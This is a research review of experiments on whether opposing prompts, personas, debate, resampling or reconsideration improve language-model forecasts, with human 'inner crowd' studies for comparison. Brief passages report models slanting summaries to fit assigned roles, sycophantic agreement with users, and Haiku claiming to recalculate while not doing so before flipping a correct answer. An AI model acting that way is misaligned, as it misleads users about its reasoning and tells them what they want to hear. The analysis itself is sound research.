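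Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer studied something closer to advocacy in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025). They had models summarise court decisions in roles such as judge, prosecutor and attorney. The summaries included facts and reasoning selectively, in ways that suited the role, even when the prompt asked for balance.

A more recent experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from four studies of political opinion, without assigning them a persona. In one of the original studies, Americans read about a 2007 energy law. Some expected to have to justify their party affiliation afterwards, and their opinions moved closer to their party's position. The researchers used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to check whether each model's answers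 rose and fell across the experimental conditions as people's had. The highest value in any study was 0.53, and only three of the 22 values they could calculate were statistically significant.

They could not calculate the other 18 because the models too often declined to give an opinion. The models were also mostly small ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. The test measured whether models resemble people, not whether they are biased. A model that leaned heavily towards one conclusion would also have a low correlation if it did so in different conditions from people.

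The results are compatible because the prompts differ. Expecting to justify their party affiliation affects people because they already have one. A model has no affiliation to defend unless the prompt gives it a persona. With a persona, it may write what it predicts a Republican or a prosecutor would write, and it could do so without anything like a wish to reach that conclusion. This distinction hardly matters to someone using the forecast, because imitation and motivation would both shift the forecast.

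One of Pate and colleagues' findings fits this explanation less well. In the study of opinions on fracking and carbon nanotubes, they gave some models demographic personas, and the answers still did not follow the human pattern. They suggest that motivational cues don't affect models even with personas. The results may differ because Dash's group compared answers with the correct ones, while Pate's group compared them with human averages. A persona could lead a model to misread evidence without making it respond to a warning or a correction as people do. The choice of personas may also matter, since Dash's political personas had an obvious side on gun control, whereas age or income implies much less about a person's views on carbon nanotubes.

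None of these experiments told a model to argue for an answer and then asked for its own probability. There is good evidence that a role changes what a model reports, but other experiments are needed to measure how much arguing for an answer changes the model's later forecast.

### Keeping the advocate and the judge apart

A biased advocate may do no harm if its arguments only serve as material for a separate judge with no side to defend, just as courts don't leave the verdict to the prosecutor. Some bias could be useful, since debaters whose beliefs matched their assigned side scored slightly higher, though this evidence is weak. The roles are also easier to separate with a model than with a person, because a model starts each new conversation without the bias, while a human debater is still biased the next day.

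This reply works only if the judge does not share the advocate's context. If an experimenter tells a model to argue for yes and then asks for its honest probability, the instruction and the one-sided case are still part of the input. The failed debiasing prompts suggest that adding "now be neutral" will not reliably cancel their effect. The simulated dialogue that Schoenegger's group tested does not meet this condition because it takes place in one response. A debate that ends with a vote among the debaters does not meet it either. A separate judge receives the question, the evidence and the arguments in a new conversation, with no instruction to favour a side.

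The judge also needs access to evidence that the advocates did not select. Autor summarises a 2003 experiment by Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky in which people questioned suspects about a staged theft. Some interrogators had heard that 80% of suspects were guilty, and others had heard 20%. Observers who only listened to recordings judged 40% of suspects guilty when the interrogator expected guilt and 30% when the interrogator expected innocence. Actual guilt made only a slightly larger difference, with observers judging 42% of guilty suspects and 28% of innocent ones to be guilty. The effect of the interrogator's expectation fell just short of statistical significance, but it illustrates how bias could reach a separate judge through the material that judge receives. A model that reads only a prosecutor's summary of a case, as models did in the experiment by Cho's group, would be in a similar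 position.

Both sides need advocates of about equal ability. A judge who reads a neutral forecast and one attack on it sees more reasons against the forecast than for it and has to allow for that, which people often fail to do. The debaters knew they had spent their 15 minutes preparing one side, yet they did not fully correct for it when they estimated the facts.

Finally, the judge has to base its conclusion on the quality of the arguments. Pate and colleagues compared models' ratings of the strength of arguments for and against a policy with the models' support for that policy. Among people, the correlations between the two across conditions were 0.79 and 0.90 in the two studies that measured both. The correlations were lower for every model, with o3-mini the most consistent at 0.67 and 0.66. Support for a policy can reasonably depend on more than the arguments supplied, so this is only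 indirect evidence about how models judge facts. But it means a designer can't assume that a model's verdict follows from its own assessment of the arguments.

Meeting all these conditions removes only the bias that comes from the role. Copies of one model still share mistaken beliefs. An arrangement with two advocates and a judge also has to outperform at least three plain samples.

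## Do opposing prompts change a model's errors or only its wording?

A model told to argue against its own forecast will write different sentences, but its final number may still be wrong in the same way. The four views predict different results when an experimenter prompts one model to take opposing viewpoints, with no exchange between separate copies.

| View | Errors of the opposed answers | Accuracy |
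|---|---|---|
| Averaging | less correlated than those of plain samples | each answer may be slightly worse, but their average beats the average of as many plain samples |
| Argument | smaller, wherever the other side exposes a mistake | a single answer improves once the model has considered both sides |
| Independence | as correlated as those of plain samples | the average is no better than that of plain samples |
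| Advocacy-bias | pulled towards the assigned sides | each answer is worse, and the average is at best as good as that of plain samples |

A lower error correlation wouldn't settle the dispute, because it is consistent with both the averaging and advocacy-bias views, and adding random noise to the answers would also lower it. A more useful measure is the accuracy of the combined answer when each method uses the same amount of compute.

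### Arguing both sides in a single reply

Schoenegger and colleagues compared 37 instructions with a control prompt that only asked for a probability. They tested every prompt on the same 100 yes-or-no questions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all released in 2024. The questions came from ForecastBench and resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended.

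Several of the instructions involved opposing sides. In "Simulated debate", the model had to write a three-turn debate between two skilled debaters, analyze their arguments and then give a probability. In "Premortem", it had to imagine that the event had happened and explain how, then imagine that it had not and explain why. In "Pros and cons", it had to give reasons on both sides before making its forecast. In the table, a negative change is an improvement.

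| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average distance of forecasts from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Control | – | 13.4 points |
| Pros and cons | −0.009 | 15.2 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | 15.4 |
| Self-critique | −0.004 | 16.5 |
| Simulated debate | −0.003 | 13.9 |
| Simulated dialogue | +0.009 | 13.9 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 19.9 |
| Propose, evaluate, select | +0.033 | 17.5 |

Only the last two changes are statistically significant, and both are for the worse. A simpler analysis that didn't account for repeated questions and models found three helpful prompts. Two asked about base rates or frequencies and one asked for a general principle, so none relied on opposition.

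These results make a large benefit from arguing with oneself in one reply unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one. The standard errors are about 0.005, so the true effect of simulated debate could plausibly range from an improvement of 0.014 to a worsening of 0.008. Defenders of the argument view can also object to the questions. Some were about whether an interest rate, or the temperature at a French airport, would be higher a week later. The models had no access to news, so arguing the other side could turn up little. The premortem prompt also told them to look back from a year later, although the questions resolved within weeks.

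The opposing prompts changed the forecasts. Across questions, the difference in Brier score between simulated debate and the control had a standard deviation of 0.147. The difference between two squared errors equals the difference between the forecasts times the sum of their errors, and that sum was typically about 0.9. The debate therefore moved a typical forecast by roughly 16 percentage points, but the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled. By the same rough calculation, asking for step-by-step reasoning moved forecasts by 14 points and repeating the question moved them by 10, so much of the movement was not due to opposition.

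On the averaging view, this test left out the important step of averaging the new forecast with the control. Averaging two forecasts improves on the mean of their scores by a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. That gain would be about 0.007 for simulated debate and the control, and about 0.005 for the step-by-step forecast and the control, so most of the benefit doesn't require an opponent.

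In a second study, Schoenegger's group added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini and a longer prompt. With this prompt, the model listed and rated reasons the answer might be no, did the same for yes, gave a probability and then checked whether that probability was too confident or not confident enough. Across all six models, the prompt raised the Brier score by 0.004, which was not significant. The reasoning models' results were largely the same as the others'. Because o1 and o1-mini date from 2024, the figures may not hold for current models.

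All of these prompts put both sides in one reply, so they don't test a system that writes a case for yes and a case for no in separate calls.

### Several estimates in a single reply

The most harmful prompt in the table had the model propose five candidate answers with reasons, evaluate each, and choose the most promising. Schoenegger's group suggests that the models struggled to propose and evaluate competing predictions at the same time. The prompt also used only one of the five candidates, so it could not benefit from averaging.

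*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, from November 2026, averages all five estimates and also covers newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In one example, GPT-6.1 Sol is given a description of Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking and recording birds, and estimates how likely he is to be a long-haul truck driver who belongs to a birdwatching club. When prompted for one number, the model answered 2%. When prompted for five weighted estimates, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

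The model wrote each of these five numbers with the earlier ones in view, so they are not independent estimates. They rise in order and surround the direct answer, as one would expect if the model had one answer and only put a range around it. Averaging such a range gives back the original answer, including any error in it. Five separate calls could have produced some answers far from 2%.

Asking a model to weight its candidate answers can also make the answers worse. One part of the study compared prompts that asked for several candidates with and without weights. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on base-rate problems and by 2.05 points on problems with matched wordings. It also widened the gap between answers to differently worded versions of the same problem by 3.88 points. When the researcher weighted the candidates in the same replies equally, each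 of these figures changed by less than 0.07 points, so the harm came from changes in the candidates themselves rather than from how they were averaged.

Another part of the study shows how this can happen. The researcher told a model that an outcome had occurred, then asked for its probability, which should be 100%. Asking gpt-oss-120b for five estimates increased its error on this task, because a request for five different numbers encourages a model to express doubt even when the outcome is certain. This was the only one of 45 preregistered comparisons in which the effect exceeded the minimum size the researcher had set in advance as meaningful, so for most models and tasks the five-estimate format made little difference either way.

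None of these prompts instructed the model to disagree with itself, but a dialectical prompt also includes the model's first number, so the model's second number may depend on the first in a similar way.

### Personas in separate calls

Designers who use separate calls often give each one its own persona to make the answers more varied. *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025) tested whether this improves economic forecasts. GPT-4o answered 50 rounds of a quarterly European Central Bank survey of professional forecasters, which covers inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. The study compared answers given under 2,368 economic-expert personas with those from 100 runs without a persona.

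The average error with personas differed from the error without them by 0.01 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.31). The personas' forecasts of inflation for the current year also varied little, typically with a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, compared with 0.16 among the human forecasters. Every persona received the same central bank press release and recent figures, which seem to have determined the forecast almost completely. This is close to what the independence view predicts, since thousands of different persona descriptions produced nearly the same forecast.

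However, the experiment did not test opposing views. Iadisernia and Camassa deliberately removed personas with opinions, such as an economist who was optimistic about American growth and a technologist who thought central banks manipulate markets. The remaining personas differed in what they studied, but nothing in their descriptions would lead one to expect higher inflation than another. Iadisernia and Camassa suggest adversarial perspectives as a better way to produce variety. They also cite an earlier experiment by Hansen and colleagues on the equivalent American survey, where removing personas modelled on the real participants made forecasts less accurate.

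*How AI Forecasts AI Jobs* (Osborn, Valecha and colleagues, 2025) reported more favourable results. It tested how well models predicted job postings and AI-related employment by sector, using personas such as an HR manager, an AI researcher and a policy researcher. Persona prompts had advantages on short-term trends, and structured task prompts made forecasts more stable. Performance varied a lot between sectors and time horizons.

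These personas contain forecasting advice as well as a character, which may explain the difference. The HR manager has to "cap implausible year-over-year spikes", the industry researcher has to assume a return to equilibrium after shocks, and the economics researcher has to "dampen extremes and smooth trajectories". An instruction to avoid extreme predictions could improve a forecast without any persona, so the benefit may have come from the advice.

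*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova et al., 2026) measured error correlation between personas directly. Three open-weight models judged which of two stories was more similar to a third, using 200 sets of stories. Eighteen personas were "practitioners", such as a psychoanalyst, a postcolonial critic and a data scientist, most of whom had a particular way of reading or analysing a text. The other 13 were lay characters, including a taxi driver and a pirate. In the table, the figure for practitioners comes first and the one for lay characters second.

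| Model | Average accuracy of one persona | Error correlation | Accuracy of the group's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three combined | 71.0% / 71.7% | 0.39 / 0.46 | 76.0% / 75.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 69.2% / 69.6% | 0.37 / 0.41 | 74.2% / 73.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% / 73.1% | 0.52 / 0.62 | 74.1% / 74.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 57.3% / 56.8% | 0.21 / 0.24 | 60.2% / 59.1% |

With the three models combined, the practitioners were individually less accurate than the lay characters, but their errors were less correlated and their vote was more accurate, as the averaging view predicts. The vote's advantage was only 0.7 percentage points, or one or two of the 200 sets, and it shrank to half a point when the researchers drew random groups of 13 practitioners to match the number of lay characters. On Gemma, the practitioners' errors were much less correlated than the lay characters', but the practitioners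 were individually two points less accurate and their vote was slightly worse.

The results for gpt-oss-20b show why a low correlation between personas' errors is not enough by itself. Its personas had the least correlated errors but also the least accurate votes. When the researchers ran the same persona on the same stories ten times, its answer differed from its most common answer 28% of the time, compared with 8% for Gemma. Much of the apparent variety between gpt-oss-20b's personas must therefore have been random.

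Some personas clearly changed the answers and not just the explanations. Gemma was right 66.2% of the time as a feminist literary critic and 74.5% as a high school student. These differences may not all reflect errors, because human annotators of the same material agreed only weakly about which stories were similar. A feminist reading can be reasonable even if it isn't in the answer key. Forecasting questions have less of this problem, since the event either happens or doesn't.

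It was also hard to predict which personas would help. The best combination of eight that the researchers found was right on 82.0% of the stories used for the search, but on 70.5% of 400 new sets, about the same as a simple vote among all the personas. They did not run the models without personas, so it is unclear whether 31 personas would beat 31 plain samples.

### Advocates that abandon their side

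The experiments so far assume that a model adopts the viewpoint in its prompt. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tested this assumption in TRUST, a system that has three models evaluate political statements. A critical advocate looks for weaknesses in the statement, a charitable advocate looks for its valid core or the good intention behind it, and a balanced advocate takes no position. Each also receives a fact-check. Dietrich had another model, Mistral Large, read the advocates' reasoning and classify it as critical, balanced or charitable.

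The table shows how often two of the advocates kept to their role on 30 statements about American politics, with five runs per statement. The rows give the advocate's own rating of the statement's factual argument.

| Factual rating | Charitable advocate (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Critical advocate (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (lowest) | no cases | 100% |
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 0% | 78% |
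| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 51% | 0% (only two runs) |
| +1 (largely plausible) | 100% | 0% |
| +2 (verified) | 100% (only four runs) | 0% |

Both advocates kept to their role when they judged that the facts supported it, and usually dropped it otherwise. For example, the critical advocate had to challenge the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run. Mainstream economics supports that claim, and the advocate defended it in two of five runs. When Claude failed as the charitable advocate, it often argued against the statement outright.

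The advocates supplied the factual ratings themselves, so a hostile reading of a statement could have produced both the low rating and the critical text. A test on German statements gives better evidence that the fact-check matters. When Dietrich replaced the fact-checker with one that found almost twice as many contradictions, Claude kept to the charitable role 33% of the time, down from 48%. The same change made no significant difference on English statements.

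Mistral Large kept to the charitable role in 67% of English runs, compared with 39% for Claude. But Mistral was also the classifier, so it was judging its own writing. Dietrich concludes that no prompt can remove the problem, which goes further than the evidence from two prompts. Both prompts told the advocate that fact-checks take priority over its role, so an advocate that stopped defending a refuted statement was partly following instructions.

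An advocate that won't defend a false claim is partly reassuring for someone who wants accurate answers, since it limits the harm that the advocacy-bias view predicts. But if the fact-check is mistaken, the advocate who should challenge it may repeat the mistake. A designer who averages a case for and a case against may also be averaging two answers from the same side, which is just resampling with a longer prompt. Advocates may keep to their roles more often in forecasting, where no fact-check can settle the question in advance. Even so, Claude kept to its assigned role only about half the time on statements that it rated as opinion or unverifiable, so a designer would need to read the arguments to know whether they cover both sides.

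### What plain resampling gains

*Probing LLM World Models* measured how much repeated sampling improves estimates of quantities, using 30 answers to each question, such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. A single answer from Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0 was off by 6.6 times the true number on average, while the median of 30 samples was off by 0.5 times. The mean of the same samples was off by 3.1 times, because a few absurd guesses can distort a mean much more than a median.

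The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the most capable gained least. GPT-4's error fell only from 1.04 to 1.00 times the true number, well within the margin of error. Repetition also did not remove shared bias. In state-by-state forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election, the medians were the most accurate answers overall but still leaned towards the Democrats. The benefit was less consistent for a German election.

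In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.1 with web search gave probabilities for 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. A single forecast had a Brier score of 0.152, and the mean of ten had a score of 0.142. That gain of 0.010 is slightly larger than the estimated gain from any opposing prompt that Schoenegger's group tested, but it took ten forecasts per question. The ten runs were also not pure repetition, because each did its own searches and could find different articles.

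Averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of their random variance, so a gain of 0.010 implies a variance of about 0.011. Two plain runs therefore typically differed by about 15 percentage points, nearly as much as simulated debate moved the older models' forecasts. By the same arithmetic, averaging two runs would give more than half of the gain from averaging ten, for a score of about 0.146.

Yuan's group also had the system forecast the negation of each question, such as the probability that a candidate will not win, which is a mild way of making a model consider the other side. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but the average squared gap was 0.047, equivalent to a typical gap of 22 percentage points. Most of this gap was noise, since averaging ten runs of each version reduced the squared gap to 0.011. If the noise was independent between runs, a gap of about 8 or 9 points would remain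 after unlimited averaging. So reversing the question does change the model's answer consistently, but by much less than a single pair of forecasts suggests.

This change made the forecasts less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.176 for the negated questions against 0.152 for the plain ones. The published figures imply that averaging each forecast with its reversed counterpart would not help either. The average score of the two versions is 0.164, and averaging the forecasts would lower it by a quarter of the squared gap between them, or 0.012. The result, 0.152, is no better than a single plain forecast and worse than the 0.146 expected from averaging two plain forecasts, which takes the same number of runs. As the averaging view holds, a worse second answer can still help, but this one was too much worse. An instruction to look for reasons might do better than a reversed question, which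 only changes the wording.

Yuan's group trained a smaller model to revise each forecast after reading forecasts on related questions and the reasoning behind them. Each set averaged about seven questions, including the original question's negation, rival outcomes, and stricter or looser versions. This method reduced the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% for averaging ten plain runs, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. A model trained without the reasoning reduced the score by only 2.7%.

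That supports the argument view's claim that reasons matter, but the reasons did not have to come from different questions. Another model, trained to read ten plain runs of the original question instead, reduced the Brier score by 8.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 9.3%. The plain version used somewhat more forecasts per question. Both models learned from past outcomes, so some of their improvement may come from correcting GPT-5.1's recurring errors, which an untrained judge could not do in the same way.

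## On which questions does forced disagreement do harm?

When Schoenegger's group had models write a simulated debate, some forecasts improved and others got worse by nearly as much. If the losses occur on recognisable kinds of question, a designer could ask for disagreement only on other kinds, but can do little about losses that occur at random. Psychologists have disputed since 2022 whether the harm depends on the kind of question. The dispute began with an instruction to answer as a friend one often disagrees with.

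### Answering as a friend who disagrees

In *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People’s Quantitative Estimates*, Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022) report five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants estimated quantities such as the weight of the Liberty Bell, then unexpectedly had to estimate them again. Some made a second guess, while others pictured a friend with very different opinions and answered as that friend. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy more when the second came from the disagreeing friend's perspective. The researchers' poster about these experiments, *Taking a disagreeing perspective improves the accuracy of inner crowds*, gives an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations.

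To test whether imagining anyone else's answer would work as well as imagining a disagreeing friend's, one experiment added a group who answered as a friend they often agree with. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’* reports that this group did about as well as people who just guessed again. When asked for the most extreme answer that they or their friend would consider, participants gave the most extreme answers for the disagreeing friend, so the instruction to answer as that friend seems to weaken the pull of the first answer.

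In the final experiment, the instruction backfired on questions with answers near the end of the scale, such as what percentage of US adults own a cell phone (95%). Someone who first says 90% is 5 points off. If the imagined friend says 60%, the average of the two estimates is 75%, which is 20 points off.

### Why the choice of questions matters

Fiechter (2024) reanalysed the data in *Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* and concluded that the overall benefit was illusory. The original analysis allowed some questions to be harder than others but assumed that the instruction had the same effect on all of them. If the effect varies, the result depends partly on which questions the researchers chose, because they are a small sample of those that could have been asked.

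Suppose the instruction reduces squared error by 100 on half of all questions and increases it by 100 on the other half, so its true average effect is zero. If an experiment uses ten questions and seven happen to be of the first kind, it will show an average improvement of 40. About one in six ten-question experiments will include at least seven. Recruiting more people makes this average more precise, but only adding questions brings it closer to zero.

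The 2022 experiments used between 6 and 12 questions each. Under Fiechter's analysis, the first experiment, with 880 people and 10 questions, had only a 27% chance of detecting a benefit of 0.3 standard deviations. The reanalysis shows that the data can't support a claim about questions in general, but it is only weak evidence against a benefit. Fiechter also noticed that the instruction helped on some questions where first guesses were far from the truth.

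### Hard questions and easy ones

Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, accepted the criticism and ran three more experiments with 2,884 people. The first two used 120 questions with percentages as answers, and each participant answered ten of them twice. The third used 30 of the same questions. In the table, the first figure is for people who guessed again and the second is for those who answered as the disagreeing friend.

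| Experiment | People | Estimates on opposite sides of the truth | Correlation between the two estimates | Reduction in squared error from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,193 | 21% / 36% | 0.74 / 0.33 | 57 / 77 |
| Second | 1,196 | 18% / 42% | 0.77 / 0.33 | 44 / 73 |
| Third | 495 | 22% / 35% | 0.78 / 0.33 | 58 / 108 |

The instruction greatly increased bracketing in all three experiments, but its overall effect on accuracy was uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero only in the second experiment, and just barely. All three differences favour the disagreeing friend, but the experiments shared questions, so they are not three independent confirmations.

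The effect was clearer after the researchers ranked the questions by the average squared error of people's first guesses. The next table shows, for each group of 30 questions, how many the disagreeing friend produced the larger gain on.

| Questions | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 11 | 9 |
| Moderately easy | 12 | 21 |
| Moderately difficult | 20 | 14 |
| Most difficult | 20 | 22 |

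The easiest and hardest questions gave consistent results, but the two middle groups switched order between experiments. Ranking questions by the same guesses used to measure the gain can also mislead, because a question looks hard when people's first guesses happen to be unusually bad, and a less correlated second guess will then seem to help more. The third experiment avoided this by ranking the questions in advance, using earlier participants' errors. The disagreeing friend did better on 13 of the 15 hard questions and 5 of the 15 easy ones, so the difference between hard and easy questions is probably real.

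Van de Calseyde and Efendić could not tell whether participants imagined a friend's reasoning or just gave a very different number, so these gains are not evidence for the argument view.

### Deciding which way the first guess was wrong

Part of the four-step instruction from Basel is to decide whether the first estimate was too high or too low. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine studies, with 8,465 people, that tested a question of this kind. In most of them, participants estimated what share of survey respondents would, for example, own an iPad or prefer politics to sports. They then saw their guess and had to give a different one. Before doing so, some had to say whether the original guess was too high or too low.

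In the first five studies, the average beat the first guess on 47% to 55% of questions without the extra step and on 46% to 50% with it. The rate fell in all five studies, and the drop was significant in three. In one of those three, people forecast basketball results, and the rate fell from 54.8% to 50.4%, with accuracy measured against bookmakers' point spreads.

Most of the true answers were near 50%, and about three quarters of first guesses were too far from it. A fresh guess tends to fall closer to 50%, and moving toward 50% was usually right. But people who had to choose a direction seem to have started from their first guess and adjusted it, often away from 50%. Between 40% and 50% of their second guesses were more extreme than their first, compared with 29% to 45% for the others.

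Suppose someone's guesses vary randomly around the true value. Gaertig and Simmons calculate that, in their example, the average of two fresh guesses would be closer to the true value than the first guess 64% of the time. If the person instead picks a direction at random and adjusts from the first guess, the average is closer only 44% of the time. Half of the adjustments go the wrong way, and some of the rest go too far.

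If this explanation is right, the extra step should help when first guesses are too close to the middle, as they usually are for very rare or very common things. In a sixth study that tested this, the extra step lowered the average's success rate from 50.9% to 47.9% when the true answer was moderate. It raised the rate from 53.1% to 57.9% when the true answer was extreme, such as the share of people who own a television (95%) or have tried bungee jumping (5%).

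Asking people whether 50% was too high or too low did no such harm, although it made their two guesses just as similar as the original question did. The harm therefore came from the direction people moved, not from the higher correlation between guesses.

This pattern is the reverse of the one for the disagreeing-friend instruction, which did the most damage on questions with extreme answers. The risk of harm therefore depends on the instruction as well as the question. An instruction helps when it tends to push people towards the truth, and the two instructions push in different directions. The conflict with the Basel results is harder to resolve. Participants there had to think of reasons before considering the direction, which may have made their choice of direction better than a guess, but no experiment described here compares the two procedures directly.

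Asking for too many reasons can also backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once one knows it. They asked people to list either two or ten ways a historical event could have turned out differently. Listing ten made the bias worse, apparently because people found the task hard and took the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were implausible. A language model can list ten objections easily, so this mechanism may not apply, but its later objections may be weaker than its first ones.

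### How wrong the first answer has to be

These results fit the gain range, which narrows as the first answer gets closer to the truth. The same calculation can include how far an instruction moves people's answers and how often it moves them in the right direction.

Let the first estimate miss the truth by e, and let the instruction move the second estimate a distance m from the first. If the move is towards the truth, the average misses by e − m/2. If it is away from the truth, the average misses by e + m/2. When the move is in the right direction with probability p, the expected change in squared error is

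m²/4 − (2p − 1)em.

Averaging helps when this is negative, which requires p to be above one half and

e > m / [4(2p − 1)].

Suppose an instruction moves estimates by 20 points, in the right direction three times in four. Averaging the first and second answers then helps only if the first is more than 10 points off. If the first answer is 15 points off, averaging reduces the expected squared error by 50, and if it is 4 points off, averaging increases it by 60. If the instruction gets the direction right only 55% of the time, the first answer has to be more than 50 points off for averaging to help. The threshold rises when the instruction moves estimates further or gets the direction right less often. This calculation treats the size of the move and the chance of getting the direction right as fixed, although people probably find the right direction more often when they are badly wrong.

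The threshold matters most for forecasts of unlikely events. If the evidence warrants a probability of 3% and a model forecasts 5%, averaging in a second forecast helps only if that forecast is below 5%. A contrary forecast of 40% brings the average to 22.5% and adds about 0.038 to the expected Brier score. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two reasons why considering the opposite tends to move people towards the middle. They may split the difference between two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and so choose a middling answer. Either response helps an overconfident forecaster but harms one who has good reason to be nearly certain.

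For a model, passing this threshold is not enough, because an opposing prompt also has to beat a second plain sample.

### Models that doubt correct answers

Models can also become less accurate when a prompt makes them more critical. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave small language models the correct answer to a problem and had them judge whether another model's solution was correct. They tested several personas, including a "Strict" one. The table gives each judge's accuracy without a persona and then with the Strict persona.

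| Judge | Parameters | Ten-token verdict | Verdict after long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.2% → 86.9% | 87.6% → 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 87.6% → 89.0% | 87.8% → 87.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 86.8% → 86.7% | 83.7% → 78.3% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.6% → 89.8% | 87.2% → 87.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 89.5% → 89.4% | 87.9% → 87.8% |

Laddha and colleagues attribute Phi-4-mini's large drop to the persona making it second-guess correct answers. They suggest that longer reasoning gave the persona more chance to influence the verdict. The two largest judges hardly changed, so this harm depends on the model as well as the question. The opposite persona can be just as damaging. A "Lenient" prompt lowered Llama's accuracy on ten-token verdicts from 86.8% to 76.6%.

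In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. They used activation steering, rather than a prompt, to make a model behave more like a devil's advocate, a skeptic or a judge. This technique adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity. With Qwen 3 32B, the devil's-advocate pattern reduced agreement with users' philosophical opinions from 84% to about 67%.

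A model could agree with users less often simply by disagreeing with everything, so the researchers tested for this with eight true and eight false factual claims. The unsteered model, the skeptic and the judge gave the correct fact in all 16 cases. The devil's advocate gave it in 13. Its other three responses, one to a true claim and two to false ones, did not settle whether the claim was true.

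This pattern would be unexpected from a model that rejects any claim it is given, but the test is too small to rule out such a tendency. The claims were also very easy (one was that 2 + 2 = 4), so the results provide little evidence about claims in which the model has only moderate confidence. Another AI model graded the responses with access to the role that had produced each one.

### Telling a model to reconsider

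For questions with a right answer, asking a model to reconsider has two effects: it abandons some correct answers and repairs some wrong ones. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, derives the point at which they balance. Let a be the share of first answers that are correct, k the share of correct answers that the model then abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy changes by

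(1 − a)c − ak,

so reconsidering helps only if a is below c/(c + k). A model that repairs 40% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its correct ones gains if it was right less than 80% of the time.

Lee told small open-weight models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after each answer, right or wrong. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, instead asked models to revisit or criticise their own answers, without saying that anything was wrong. The first three rows below come from Lee's experiment and the rest from Stav's group. The rates are calculated from both studies' published figures.

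| Model and task | Correct at first | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, broad exam questions | 66% | 14% | 43% | 76% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 86% | 4% | 50% | 93% | +3.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, school science | 77% | 13% | 37% | 74% | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic formulas | 76% | 0% | 73% | 100% | +18.0 |
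| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35% | 38% | 20% | 34% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert-level questions | 11% | 77% | 12% | 14% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, multiple-choice reasoning | 84% | 3% | 25% | 88% | +1.1 |

Several of these changes, including both losses, are small enough to be due to chance. But the table shows why asking a model to reconsider can help on very hard questions even if it can't identify which of its answers are wrong. On the expert-level questions, Haiku abandoned about three quarters of its correct answers but still ended with more correct answers than it started with, because it had so few at first. On the logic formulas, it could check whether a proposed solution worked, and it abandoned none of its correct answers.

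Stav and colleagues found larger gains on tasks where answers are easier to verify. They also found compulsive revision in the word game Codenames, where players give one-word clues. When Haiku could revise, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

These experiments don't show that the challenge itself caused the gains. Lee's models had to give their first answer without reasoning but could write up to 1,024 tokens before the second. When the second reply was limited to 96 tokens, Qwen3-8B lost 2.6 points after the challenge instead of gaining 3.8. Much of the benefit may have come from the chance to reason. Stav's group did not compare revision with repeated sampling, so neither experiment shows that reconsidering beats resampling with the same compute.

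Other evidence is less encouraging about questions where the model has nothing to check. *Not One Belief* (2026) finds that, for short factual answers, empty challenges make models abandon correct answers, but neither challenging a model nor asking it again corrects wrong ones. If c is zero, the break-even accuracy is also zero, so reconsidering can only do harm.

An example in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) shows how a model can appear to check its work without doing so. Haiku had to run a small arithmetic program for 54 rounds and say whether the result was larger or smaller than 93.5. The correct result was 87. Haiku calculated 93, so its answer of "smaller" was still correct. After the line "I'm fairly confident this was wrong", it wrote that it would recalculate carefully, but it gave only a final value of 94 and switched to "larger". When prompted only for a final answer, it kept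 the correct one. If there are only two options, a model that accepts it was wrong can only switch to the other, but it can adjust a probability forecast by a smaller amount.

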